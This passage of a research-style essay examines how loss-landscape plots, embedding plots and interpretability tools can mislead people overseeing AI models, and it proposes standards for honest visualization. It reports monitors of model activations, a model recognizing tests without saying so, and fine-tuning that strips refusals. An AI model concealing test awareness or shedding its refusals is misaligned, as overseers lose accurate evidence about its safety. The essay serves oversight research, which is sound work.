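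Researchers also compute directions called persona vectors for personality traits. *PERSONA* (2026) describes the usual method, which takes the average activations of responses that express a trait and subtracts the average activations of responses that suppress it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested whether any direction would have the same effect. For four traits at five stages of training, the persona vectors shifted the trait 3 to 10 times as much as either of two controls.

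The first control was a random direction, which is easy to outperform in so many dimensions. The second, more convincing control used the same responses with shuffled labels, so its vector reflected how the responses varied but not the trait. The comparison is good evidence that persona vectors can steer a model, though a vector that steers well won't necessarily detect the trait reliably in new conversations.

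### How AI companies use these tools

The companies that build these models have become more interested in whether interpretability tools work in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

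Researchers still use single directions and neurons, but with more checks. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a method that reads concepts from each layer through one linear map. Some positions in the text had been adding noise to the map, so the new version largely discards the groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. They present the result as preliminary.

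In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. This doesn't contradict the BERT results, because Shone and Dunlap study neurons inside MLP layers and consider what each one adds to the output as well as which texts activate it. The neurons they studied detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

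Other tools translate activations into sentences instead of scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description can mention things that nobody thought to build a probe for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

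Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such monitoring has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but considers the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

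## What people conclude from these plots

A distorted plot does harm only if somebody believes it. Researchers have tested how data scientists, students and readers of ordinary charts interpret plots, but the main studies didn't ask anyone to read a loss surface or judge whether a neural network was safe. So most of the evidence about overseers comes from people doing other tasks.

### Data scientists and a model of incomes

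*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to AI oversight. The researchers watched 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company explore a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate score for each input feature, so one curve per feature shows the whole model. The other five had a more complex model with SHAP charts, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

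Kaur and colleagues had built four faults into the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Four participants questioned the spike. Another accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that three categories of government employee were the same. Participants caught the faults on 11 of 44 occasions, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a catch.

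Participants did better on two issues that depended less on reading the charts. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. The average participant identified about 2.5 of the six issues, yet average confidence in understanding the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment. For each of the three types of chart, fewer than 6 per cent could accurately explain what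 the score axis meant, even though everyone had access to a tutorial.

In the survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those with more experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

A GAM's curves show everything about how the model works, so missing dimensions can't explain the mistakes people made with the curves. An overseer who looks at a slice through a neural network could make the same kinds of mistake, and would also lack most of the information. But the GAM was a small model of tabular data, and nobody knows whether AI safety specialists would be equally trusting. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay users trusted such tools too much.

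### Clusters, distances and attractive plots

*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read scatter plots of high-dimensional data. Sixty participants, nearly all graduate students, looked at eight data sets, each plotted with 12 methods. They selected points, shown in grey, by drawing a loop around them. Their precision was the share of selected points that belonged to the right cluster.

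| Task | Most precise method | Its precision | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the separate clusters | UMAP | 89% | 69% |
| Select the cluster that contains a marked point | UMAP | 86% | 67% |
| Select the cluster nearest to a marked one | UMAP | 44% | 32% |
| Select the densest cluster | t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE | 41% | 29% |

People were good at finding clusters in UMAP plots but poor at judging distances in any plot. Their average precision on the distance task was 32 per cent, not far above the 28 per cent or so that picking one of the other true clusters at random would give on these data sets.

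The high scores for finding clusters come from favourable conditions. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose labelled classes were visibly separate in at least one plot. Twenty other students had picked the best settings for each method after learning how many classes there were. Every data set contained clusters, so the study couldn't measure how often people see clusters in data that have none. An overseer who finds a separate group of activations would need that error rate.

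Participants also ranked the 12 plots of each data set by how well they seemed to separate the clusters. UMAP came first, t-SNE second, and nonnegative matrix factorization, an older linear method, last. The rankings agreed fairly well with how accurately people found clusters, with a correlation of 0.73, but they were a bad guide to performance on the distance task, where nonnegative matrix factorization was practically as precise as UMAP.

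*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that visual appeal biases practitioners when they choose a plot for analysis. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look. Automatic measures of plot quality could reproduce this bias if they are based on people's choices. *DumbleDR* (2021), for example, uses the choices of people who picked out "good" and "misleading" plots of image data to predict which plots others will prefer.

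What people have just seen also affects their judgement. In five studies, *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* found that, under some conditions, people judged the separation of classes in the same scatter plot differently depending on which plots came before it. An overseer might therefore call a moderate gap clear after seeing plots with overlapping classes, but unclear after seeing plots with well-separated ones.

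It is less certain that beauty makes people trust a plot. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025), ratings of a chart's beauty accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Some people in related interviews distrusted polished charts because they looked like advertisements. In *Vistrust* (2023), people trusted charts more if they liked them or thought they looked scientific, but ratings of prettiness didn't predict trust. People might trust a smooth loss surface more because it looks scientific, but neither study tested one.

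### How specialists use t-SNE and UMAP

Specialists in data visualization make these mistakes too. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reviewed 136 papers from the field's main journals and conferences. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Many used these methods to compare the distances between clusters or the density of clusters, which neither method reliably preserves. Of the 136 papers, 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method.

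Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a readable or attractive plot with well-separated groups, and four of the 12 had done so without understanding what the settings did. Readers can't easily detect these adjustments, because the published plot doesn't show the rejected versions. Three of the researchers used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticize anything less familiar.

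The review counts mismatches between methods and tasks, so it can't show how many papers reached a false conclusion. Its list of suitable tasks is also debatable. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers and cite Xia and colleagues as evidence, but none of the four tasks in that study involved finding outliers. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, both methods pulled outliers towards the clusters, which is evidence against this use. Some uses that the review counts as correct could therefore be the most dangerous ones for an overseer.

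Jeon and colleagues also cite Xia and colleagues as showing that PCA helps people compare distances more accurately than methods such as UMAP, but the results were mixed. People's selections of the nearest cluster were more precise with UMAP (44 per cent against 39) but covered more of the cluster with PCA (74 per cent against 54). The case for PCA rests more on computational tests of how well each method preserves distances.

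*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found similar problems in papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, where PCA is much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers often used the plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that could produce spurious findings. Of 22 people who used such methods to analyse data, 13 struggled and six failed, according to a survey by Sedlmair and colleagues quoted in *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, a guide to reading projections.

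### The All of Us genomes

The All of Us research programme aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. In 2024 it published a UMAP plot of volunteers' genomes, with each point coloured by self-reported race. The plot appeared to show clearly defined clusters that matched these racial categories. Critics said it falsely implied that race is biologically determined, and that it simplified both genetic ancestry and the way societies construct race (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*).

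Nylund and colleagues call the apparently well-defined clusters an artefact of UMAP. They are right about the sharp edges and the empty space between groups, but colour should still match position to some extent, because self-reported race correlates with ancestry. Ancestry varies gradually, many people have ancestors from several populations, and most human genetic variation occurs within groups. UMAP can turn small average differences into wide gaps, and colouring the points by race makes readers more likely to see those gaps as boundaries between races.

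The critics worried that readers would misread the plot, but no survey seems to have measured how many did. The episode is therefore good evidence that a plot from a major scientific project can support a harmful misreading, but weak evidence of how common that misreading was. Later that year, Irizarry (2024) made a more general complaint in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, using a sample of population-genetic data. He considers UMAP powerful for exploring data, but warns that people who don't understand how it works can easily misinterpret the plots.

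### Warnings, training and uncertainty displays

Published warnings don't appear to have stopped the misuse of t-SNE and UMAP. Widely read guides to their pitfalls came out in 2016 and 2019, but Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they excluded papers from before those dates. This wasn't a controlled test, so misuse might have been even more common without the guides. Eight experts on these methods all agreed in interviews that misuse persists, and five partly blamed the polished software that makes t-SNE and UMAP easier to run than the alternatives.

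The evidence on training is also mixed. Most people still couldn't explain the charts after the tutorials that Kaur and colleagues provided, but people with long experience tended to read them better and more cautiously. Xia and colleagues cite a study by Lewis and colleagues in which experts judged the quality of embedding plots fairly consistently, while novices disagreed widely. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, because they could have shared a mistake.

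Changing what people see has had better results. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) tested a plot that colours points by their distance, in the full space, from one the user selects. The colours helped people answer questions about a point's surroundings, on which people with only the bare plot were prone to errors. People's confidence was barely correlated with whether they were right, unlike in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. A simpler model can help too. In that survey, people with GAM charts read them more accurately than people with SHAP charts did, and were more sceptical of the model when the feature names were wrong.

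Showing how much a plot varies between runs can mislead readers when the runs agree on a false pattern. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. For some data, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run, which a careful reader would take as a warning. But for points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell curve, the runs were almost identical, and all showed dense and sparse areas that came from noise. Someone who repeated the analysis as a check would have become more confident that these areas were real.

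Adding a little noise to the data before each run reduced this problem. Nylund and colleagues also designed ways to show the variation, such as ellipses that mark how far each point moves. They haven't yet tested whether these improve readers' judgement. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* notes that user studies of embedding plots are rare and calls for larger ones that give participants specific goals.

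There is even less evidence about how people read the other kinds of plot. For smooth loss surfaces, it comes mainly from what researchers write about their own surfaces, as with GAT. The BERT study of apparent patterns in neurons is directly about reading a model's activations, but it involved two people and lists of sentences instead of plots.

### Arguments about AI risk that start from a landscape

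Some people draw much broader conclusions from pictures of a loss landscape. One forum post proposes a "loss function of reality" that people and AI systems descend as they learn. If this function were spiky, a mind could get stuck in false beliefs, and people trying to align an AI would have trouble, as would an AI trying to improve itself. The post concludes that the function isn't spiky and has no "rabbit holes".

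The post's evidence comes from neural networks, where training rarely gets stuck at a bad local minimum. It argues that nearly all points of zero slope in high dimensions are saddle points. If a coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each direction, a point of zero slope in only 20 dimensions would have about a one in a million chance of being a minimum, and that chance would halve with every dimension added.

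The weak step in this argument is treating the sign of the curvature in each direction as a coin toss. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2$ has exactly one point of zero slope, and it is a minimum however large n is. Real loss functions also have structure, and optimizers don't stop at random points. Li, Li and Zhan found that downward curvature largely disappeared as training went on.

Even a landscape without traps would only let an optimizer reach a low loss, which doesn't guarantee truth or safe behavior. When Gilmer and colleagues continued to train a perfect classifier of two spheres, its average loss improved but its worst errors returned. Extending the conclusion from networks to minds is even less justified, because nobody has defined the loss function of reality well enough to measure it. The post was partly a reply to another blogger's drawing of a spiky landscape, which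 has the same problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, also used a picture when they disagreed in 2018, but theirs stands for a claim that experiments can partly test. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a later essay, quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function a network learns, meaning inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer, as adversarial examples do. He thought a powerful intelligence would be able to find them, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all. Christiano thought that getting every slightly altered image right probably takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

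The essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of two experiments on images. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial examples. It stayed accurate until the changes were large enough to be meaningful to a person, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to fool adversarially trained classifiers. Their changes had a length of up to 30, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart. These changes also affected what people said they saw, but random changes of length 30 did not. People therefore shared some of the networks' remaining errors.

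This supports Christiano's prediction for small changes to images, though not completely. Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed, and many defences that once looked strong have since failed against better attacks. In the two-sphere experiments, the simpler network learned the task perfectly when it was trained on fresh data throughout, as Christiano would expect. When it was trained on limited data, its boundary had faults that random sampling missed, which is close to what Yudkowsky described.

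Neither set of results addresses Yudkowsky's main concern, which is what a much more capable system could find by searching far beyond the training data. One reader of the essay objected that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every altered input. For photographs, researchers can assume that a tiny change doesn't change the label. They have no such rule for the plans of a superintelligent AI. The reader also pointed out that humans would have to supply the labels, and that adversarial examples may exist for human judgement too.

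## Standards for honest visualization

General warnings have done little to stop people misreading these plots. Specific rules for making the plots might do more, especially if overseers reject plots that break them. The table lists eight rules. Published guidelines recommend some of them, and the rest are proposals that extend those guidelines or follow from experiments on misleading plots.

| Standard | Failure it answers | Origin |
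|---|---|---|
| State the claim, and whether it concerns some, most or all directions | Readers take a clean slice as proof that nothing bad is nearby | Proposal |
| Disclose how you chose the plane, scale and settings, and how many views you tried | Authors publish the most attractive view | Published for embedding plots, proposal for slices |
| Show an optimized worst-case direction beside random ones, at equal step length | Random planes miss rare harmful directions | Proposal |
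| Give a confidence bound over many random directions | One or two slices stand in for "most directions" | Proposal |
| Make the same plot for a null case | The method produces the pattern by itself | Published in statistics, proposal for neural networks |
| Print a measure computed in the full space | Flattening hides or invents structure | Published for embedding plots, proposal for slices |
| Show variation across seeds and settings | One lucky run stands in for all | Published for embedding plots, proposal for trained networks |
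| Repeat the plot on data from a different source | The pattern belongs to the dataset, not the model | Proposal |

### Claims, choices and discarded views

The evidence a claim needs depends on whether it covers some, most or all cases. One example is enough to show that "some nearby input gets the wrong label". "Most small random changes leave refusals intact" needs a random sample, and "no change shorter than this removes refusals" needs a proof. Adding "some", "most" or "all" to a claim is easy, and although authors can still choose too strong a word, readers can then easily spot the overclaim.

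*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* contains 20 recommendations for embedding plots, several of which concern disclosure. Authors should report the software version, the settings and any range of settings they explored. For a slice, the equivalent list would include the centre, the choice of axes, any normalization, the extent, the number of grid points and the vertical scale. Authors should also say how many planes they drew. Readers can't check that number, so it is better to fix the random seed before drawing anything and publish whatever it produces.

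Authors should also label a slice as a slice, because many call loss surfaces "projections". *FuNNscope* (Doknic and Möller, 2022) compares a loss surface to an MRI image, which shows the brain's density on a single plane.

A missing or inconsistent scale can make a result impossible to interpret. Chen et al. give the noise level at which Qwen2.5-7B stays safe as 0.003 in one place, 0.01 in another and 0.03 in a third. For a model with seven billion weights, these noise levels correspond to distances of about 251, 837 and 2,510. They also report that the safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001 along one random direction, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that over 90 per cent of directions keep a perfect score at 0.01.

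### Random and worst-case directions on one graph

Chen et al. used gradient steps to search for the most harmful direction, rescaling it after each step to the length of a typical random direction. They plotted the random and worst-case curves in separate figures. Putting both on one graph would ensure that readers who see the basin in random directions also see the sharp drop in the worst-case direction. A logarithmic distance axis would also help, because the worst-case curve had already reached its lowest point at the first step they plotted.

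Searching for a cliff requires access to the weights and many gradient computations. Finding one doesn't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, because every large network probably has a cliff in some direction. The distance to the cliff might distinguish them, and so might whether it lies in a direction that real users are likely to take.

For this reason, the graph should include directions from actual fine-tuning. In the first version of their paper, Chen et al. described a rapid loss of all abilities along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. In the later version, they report that only safety collapsed, while knowledge, mathematics and coding scores stayed intact. This result is more worrying because a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests is more dangerous than a broken one.

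Authors can support a claim about most directions by counting failures among many random draws and computing an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. If 100 directions are all clean, they can say with 99 per cent confidence that more than 95.5 per cent of directions are clean. With one failure among the 100, the bound falls to 93.5 per cent. Chen et al. used 100,000 draws, but a few hundred are enough to support most captions. Anyone who reports bounds at ten distances should use 99.9 per cent confidence for each, or the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 10 per cent. The bound applies only to the step length, score and distribution of directions in the test, and it can't rule out a rare harmful direction.

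Doknic and Möller instead draw one slice for every weight. Their tool handles networks with a few dozen weights, so it can't be used on a language model. Even in a small network, slices along the axes can miss a descent along a diagonal. For example, the function $x^2 + y^2 - 3xy$ curves upwards along both axes at the origin but falls along the line $x = y$. Doknic and Möller reduce this problem by repeating the slices from many centre points.

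### Null cases and lineups

A null case is an example that lacks the structure the plot is meant to show. The lineup protocol, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a formal way of using null cases. An analyst hides the real plot among others made from simulated data and asks somebody who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) shows a lineup in which an actual election result sits among 19 simulated ones. With 20 plots, a reader who guesses will pick the real one 5 per cent of the time, so a correct choice is equivalent to a significant result at the usual 95 per cent level.

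*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains that the analyst must specify the null in advance and use the same graphical procedure for every plot in the lineup, so that the real plot does not stand out for irrelevant reasons. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that colouring the real data differently builds the difference into the design, so the lineup can no longer test for it.

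The right null depends on the claim:

- For a PCA plot of a training path, it is a random walk with the same number of steps, which would have exposed the parabola as an artefact.
- For apparent clusters of activations, it is a set of points drawn from a single bell curve with the same covariance.
- For a trained probe that separates true from false statements, it is the same probe trained on shuffled labels.
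- For a plot offered as evidence of safety, it is a model known to be unsafe.

The most useful check for an overseer is to make the same plot for a model with a known fault. If that plot looks just as clean, a clean plot is no evidence that the model under review lacks the fault.

A lineup requires 19 extra plots and a reader who has not seen the real one, but software can replace the reader. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a vision model that estimates how far each plot departs from the null. The test rejects the null if the real plot scores higher than all 19 others. Automation would make it practical to use hundreds of null plots, though somebody would have to train such a model for loss surfaces or scatter plots of activations.

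Picking the real plot out of a lineup shows only that the data differ from the null model used to generate the other plots. The training path of ResNet-50-v2 drifted slightly more than a random walk, so a sharp-eyed reader might identify it even if it had no turning point. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) adds that readers' eyesight and the plot's design affect the result, so a lineup isn't simply an unbiased test. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* cites researchers who consider a visual test generally unnecessary where a conventional numerical test exists. But in one of their experiments, where contaminated data violated the conventional test's assumptions, the visual test did much better.

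### Full-space measures and reliability scores

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* recommends printing a quality measure, such as the share of variance explained or of nearest neighbours preserved, with any embedding that plays a large part in an argument. For 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, the first two principal components explained only 6.6 per cent of the variance. With that figure beside a PCA plot, readers can see how little of the data the plot shows. For a loss surface, suitable numbers would be the mean curvature and the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian.

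Measures of how well an embedding plot preserves neighbours or distances are easy to compute but can mislead on their own. Across four data sets, t-SNE was best at preserving neighbours, while PCA and a related method were best at preserving distances, so authors could choose whichever measure makes their plot look better. The best score that any plot of the data could achieve is also usually unknown. Averages can hide errors in rare groups, which scores for individual points can help to find.

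Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, start from the fact that t-SNE positions only the points it receives and gives no rule for placing others. They create such a rule by freezing the finished plot and adding one new point x. Its place on the plot is

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(y; x)$$

where L is t-SNE's loss with every other point held fixed. They then moved x in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another that overlapped it. At 47 per cent of the way, the new dot lay in one cluster on the plot. At 48 per cent, it had jumped to the other. The data contained a gradual transition, but the plot showed two separate groups.

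The perturbation score measures this effect for each data point. A program moves the point a moderate distance along the data's main directions of variation, finds its new place on the frozen plot, and records how far the dot moved. A high score means the dot could easily have landed in a different cluster.

The singularity score detects small false fragments. Each dot sits at the bottom of a dip in L, and its score is 1 divided by the smallest curvature there. The score is high when the dip is almost flat in some direction, because a tiny change in the data would then move the dot far. A perplexity that is too low produces many high-scoring dots, scattered at random. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, whereas one version of an earlier method, scDEED, chose 3 and broke the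 data into spurious groups.

One of their tests resembles an overseer's problem. They used t-SNE to plot the activations of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, both for ordinary test images and for photographs of textures, which were not in its training data. The plot placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Within these clusters, the perturbation score ranked a texture above an ordinary image about 75 per cent of the time. The score is useful for deciding which points to inspect, but an overseer using it would still miss many of the hidden textures.

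On a laptop, the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point, or about two days for 5,000 points. An approximation that skips unpromising points reduced this to about 40 minutes. The singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

Both scores depend on the assumption that changing one data point barely moves the others. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, deleting one changed the layout by 3 to 7 per cent. But Bergam and colleagues built a dataset in which adding a single point destroyed the visible clusters, so authors should check the assumption on their own data. A low score also doesn't mean that the width of the gap between two clusters is meaningful.

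### Topological summaries of the loss

Another way to look beyond two dimensions is to sample the loss in three to five dimensions and draw a summary of its shape. The method works like a rising flood, in which a pool forms at each local minimum and neighbouring pools merge at the lowest pass between them. When two pools merge, the one with the shallower bottom is no longer counted separately. The height from its bottom to the pass is called its persistence, and it measures the barrier between that minimum and a better one.

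Suppose the loss at seven points along a line is 6, 1, 4, 2, 3, 0 and 6. As an imagined water level rises, pools form at levels 0, 1 and 2. At level 3, the pool that began at 2 merges with the deepest one, so its persistence is 3 − 2 = 1. At level 4, the pool that began at 1 also merges, so its persistence is 4 − 1 = 3. A merge tree records which pools join and at what level, and a persistence barcode draws each pool as a bar whose length is its persistence. Both work in any number of dimensions because they need only the loss at each point and a list of which points are neighbours.

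In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024) turn the merge tree back into a picture. They sample the loss along the three or four Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and link each sampled point to its nearest neighbours. Each branch of the tree becomes a basin, whose width represents the number of points it contains and whose colour represents their average loss.

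Geniesse and colleagues plotted loss profiles for networks trained to solve a simple equation for a moving wave, training five networks for each setting. The profile was a steep funnel when training succeeded and a flatter but rougher bowl when it failed. The bowl was flatter because changing the weights of a network that has learned nothing useful hardly affects its error, so an overseer who equates flatness with quality would have preferred the failed networks. The profiles agreed well across seeds where training clearly succeeded or clearly failed, but varied near the transition, where a single plot could have suggested either outcome.

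Chen and colleagues calculate their smoothness score, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD), from the merge tree, with lower values for smoother surfaces:

$$\text{SMAD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \frac{p_i}{R}\cdot\frac{w_i}{N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the persistence of basin i, R the range of the loss, $w_i$ the number of sampled points in the basin, N the total number of points and |S| the number of basins. For three image classifiers, SMAD was 0.13 after normal training, 0.23 after too little training and 0.29 after memorizing a small dataset. But because the score is divided by the number of basins, adding 98 tiny pits to a surface with two large basins would cut it to about a fiftieth of its value, although the surface would be rougher.

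The evidence that SMAD predicts performance on unfamiliar data is also thin. Across six networks that predict chemical reactions, SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on new experiments, but the networks' ordinary error on familiar data had a correlation of 0.90, calculated from the same table. Chen and colleagues report that adding SMAD to the ordinary error improved predictions, but they too advise caution because the sample is so small.

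Sampling is the main computational burden. On one graphics processor, Chen and colleagues needed 73 seconds for a two-dimensional surface and 927 seconds for a three-dimensional one. If each further dimension multiplied the time by the same factor, a five-dimensional surface would take about 42 hours. A topological summary describes only the sampled subspace and misses narrow pits between grid points. It also discards direction, so it can't show where a harmful change lies.

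### Ensemble displays and data from elsewhere

Two runs of UMAP on the same data can differ, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell which parts would change. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* presents ways to show many runs together. Each run may be rotated or flipped, so Nylund and colleagues first align the runs with a reference run. They then take each data point's median position and show the variation in one of five ways.

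| Display | Best for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median positions, coloured by amount of movement | Finding unstable points | Doesn't show where they go |
| Several runs side by side | Seeing clusters split or merge | Hard to follow single points |
| An ellipse around each point | Comparing the range of movement | Misleading if a point jumps between two places |
| Lines between successive positions | Seeing how unstable points move | Hides stable points |
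| Combined density of all runs | Finding regions that stay dense | Hides single points |

For the side-by-side display, Nylund and colleagues rank the runs by their distance from the reference and pick evenly spaced ones, which prevents authors from choosing only runs that agree. The ellipses can mislead when a point lands in one cluster in half the runs and in another in the rest, because the ellipse is then centred on the empty space between them. A median position can also fall where no run put the point. For example, three runs that place a point at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1) have their coordinate medians at (1, 1). Nylund and colleagues prefer the median to an average because they expect every median position to occur in at least one run, but that holds only for each coordinate separately.

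Runs can also show the same pattern when it comes from noise, so Nylund and colleagues tried adding noise to the data before each run. Adding 1 or 5 per cent had little effect on standard quality measures. Larger amounts made the preservation of neighbours worse but generally improved measures of overall layout.

The largest data sets had as few as 10 runs, and every run used UMAP's default settings, so authors need to vary the settings separately. More runs cannot correct an error that every run shares, such as exaggerated gaps between clusters.

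Varying the seed takes much more compute when the plot shows training, because each seed requires training a new network. This is feasible for small classifiers, and one bad run in three was enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting in a training method that otherwise looked sound. Retraining a large language model to improve a figure is impractical, so the caption should say that the plot shows a single training run.

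Repeating the analysis on data from another source usually takes less work than repeating it with different random seeds. In BERT, neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of sentences had a different meaning in another, and changing the seed alone would not have revealed this. The second dataset should differ in wording, length and origin, not just contain new examples. But even agreement between two sources doesn't guarantee that the pattern will hold in a third.

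### A basin plot rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes a basin plot for Qwen2.5-7B, made using Peng and colleagues' method. It shows the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests, at 20 steps along each of two random directions. The caption reads, "The model stays safe under large changes to its weights, so it is safe to fine-tune."

The first half should say "most random changes" instead of "changes", and the second half doesn't follow. Peng and colleagues claim more carefully that safety remains intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin. This is true by definition if "basin" means the region where the model is safe. If it means the region visible in random directions, the results of Chen et al. contradict the claim, because harmful fine-tuning moved the weights only about a tenth of the way to the basin's edge. *AsFT* likewise criticizes early basin plots for treating all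 directions in weight space as equivalent.

The new figure has two panels. The left panel shows the share of harmful requests the model refuses against the distance its weights have moved, on a logarithmic scale. It includes every random direction in the sample, the worst direction from a search, and the directions of three real fine-tuning runs. A dot marks where each fine-tuned model ended. A thin second line for each direction shows the general knowledge score, so readers can tell a model that has stopped refusing from one that can no longer write sentences. The right panel shows the null case, LLaMA2, which has a basin in random directions but lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset.

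Using published results, the caption could read:

> Most random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B leave its refusals intact, but fine-tuning on harmful requests removes them at a much shorter distance from the original weights. This figure does not show that the model is safe to fine-tune. Grey shows random directions, where the average safety score at distance 251 is at least 0.9 (99% confidence). Red shows the most harmful direction that a gradient search found. Safety had collapsed by the first step tested in that direction, so the edge of the safe basin may be closer than that step. Orange shows fine-tuning on harmful requests, which ended at distance 27, and blue shows two runs on general instructions (Alpaca), which ended at 38 and 101. These results come from one model and one set of test requests. In the right panel, LLaMA2 also has a basin, but after fine-tuning on a small harmful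 dataset it failed to refuse 85% of harmful requests.

Chen et al. would have to settle which noise level they tested before printing the distance of 251. They should also add the number of random directions and the seed. They used requests from AdvBench both to fine-tune and to measure safety, so the figure needs a second set of requests. It also covers only two kinds of fine-tuning data. A developer deciding whether customers may fine-tune the model would learn more by fine-tuning copies on a range of datasets and testing each copy. The plot could then help explain the results.

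### Failed searches, unread captions and exploration

The strongest of these standards depends on a search that can fail. Gradient-based attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere missed most of its errors, and a "worst-case" curve from such an attack would have looked reassuringly flat. A curve from a failed search, labelled as the worst case, may be more misleading than no curve at all. Authors should label the curve "worst direction found" and describe the search, including the number of restarts and the losses they tried.

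Developers can also test the search on a planted weakness, as Zhang and colleagues did for attacks on images. In weight space, they could build a model with a known harmful direction and check whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, a flat curve from that search is weak evidence that a model has no harmful directions. A search that does find the planted direction may still miss others.

Another objection is that nobody reads long captions, and evidence on existing guidance supports it. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers often interpret plots in ways that published guidelines advise against, such as treating distances between t-SNE clusters as distances in the original data. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, few people could explain the charts even with a tutorial available.

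The most important information should be in the picture or in the caption's first sentence, because readers can skip a warning about worst-case directions more easily than a red line that drops to zero. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* recommends removing tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP plots because they make distances look measurable. No study has tested whether the rewritten basin plot would improve anyone's judgement. The detailed part of the caption is mainly for the few people who decide whether to approve a model, and they can insist on it.

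Applying all eight standards to every plot would also be a mistake. Researchers may draw dozens of plots to get ideas, and most lead nowhere. Requiring a worst-case search for each would only discourage people from exploring. Saving the settings and counting the views is enough at this stage. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* makes a similar distinction, accepting embedding plots as a source of hypotheses but not as support for definitive statements.

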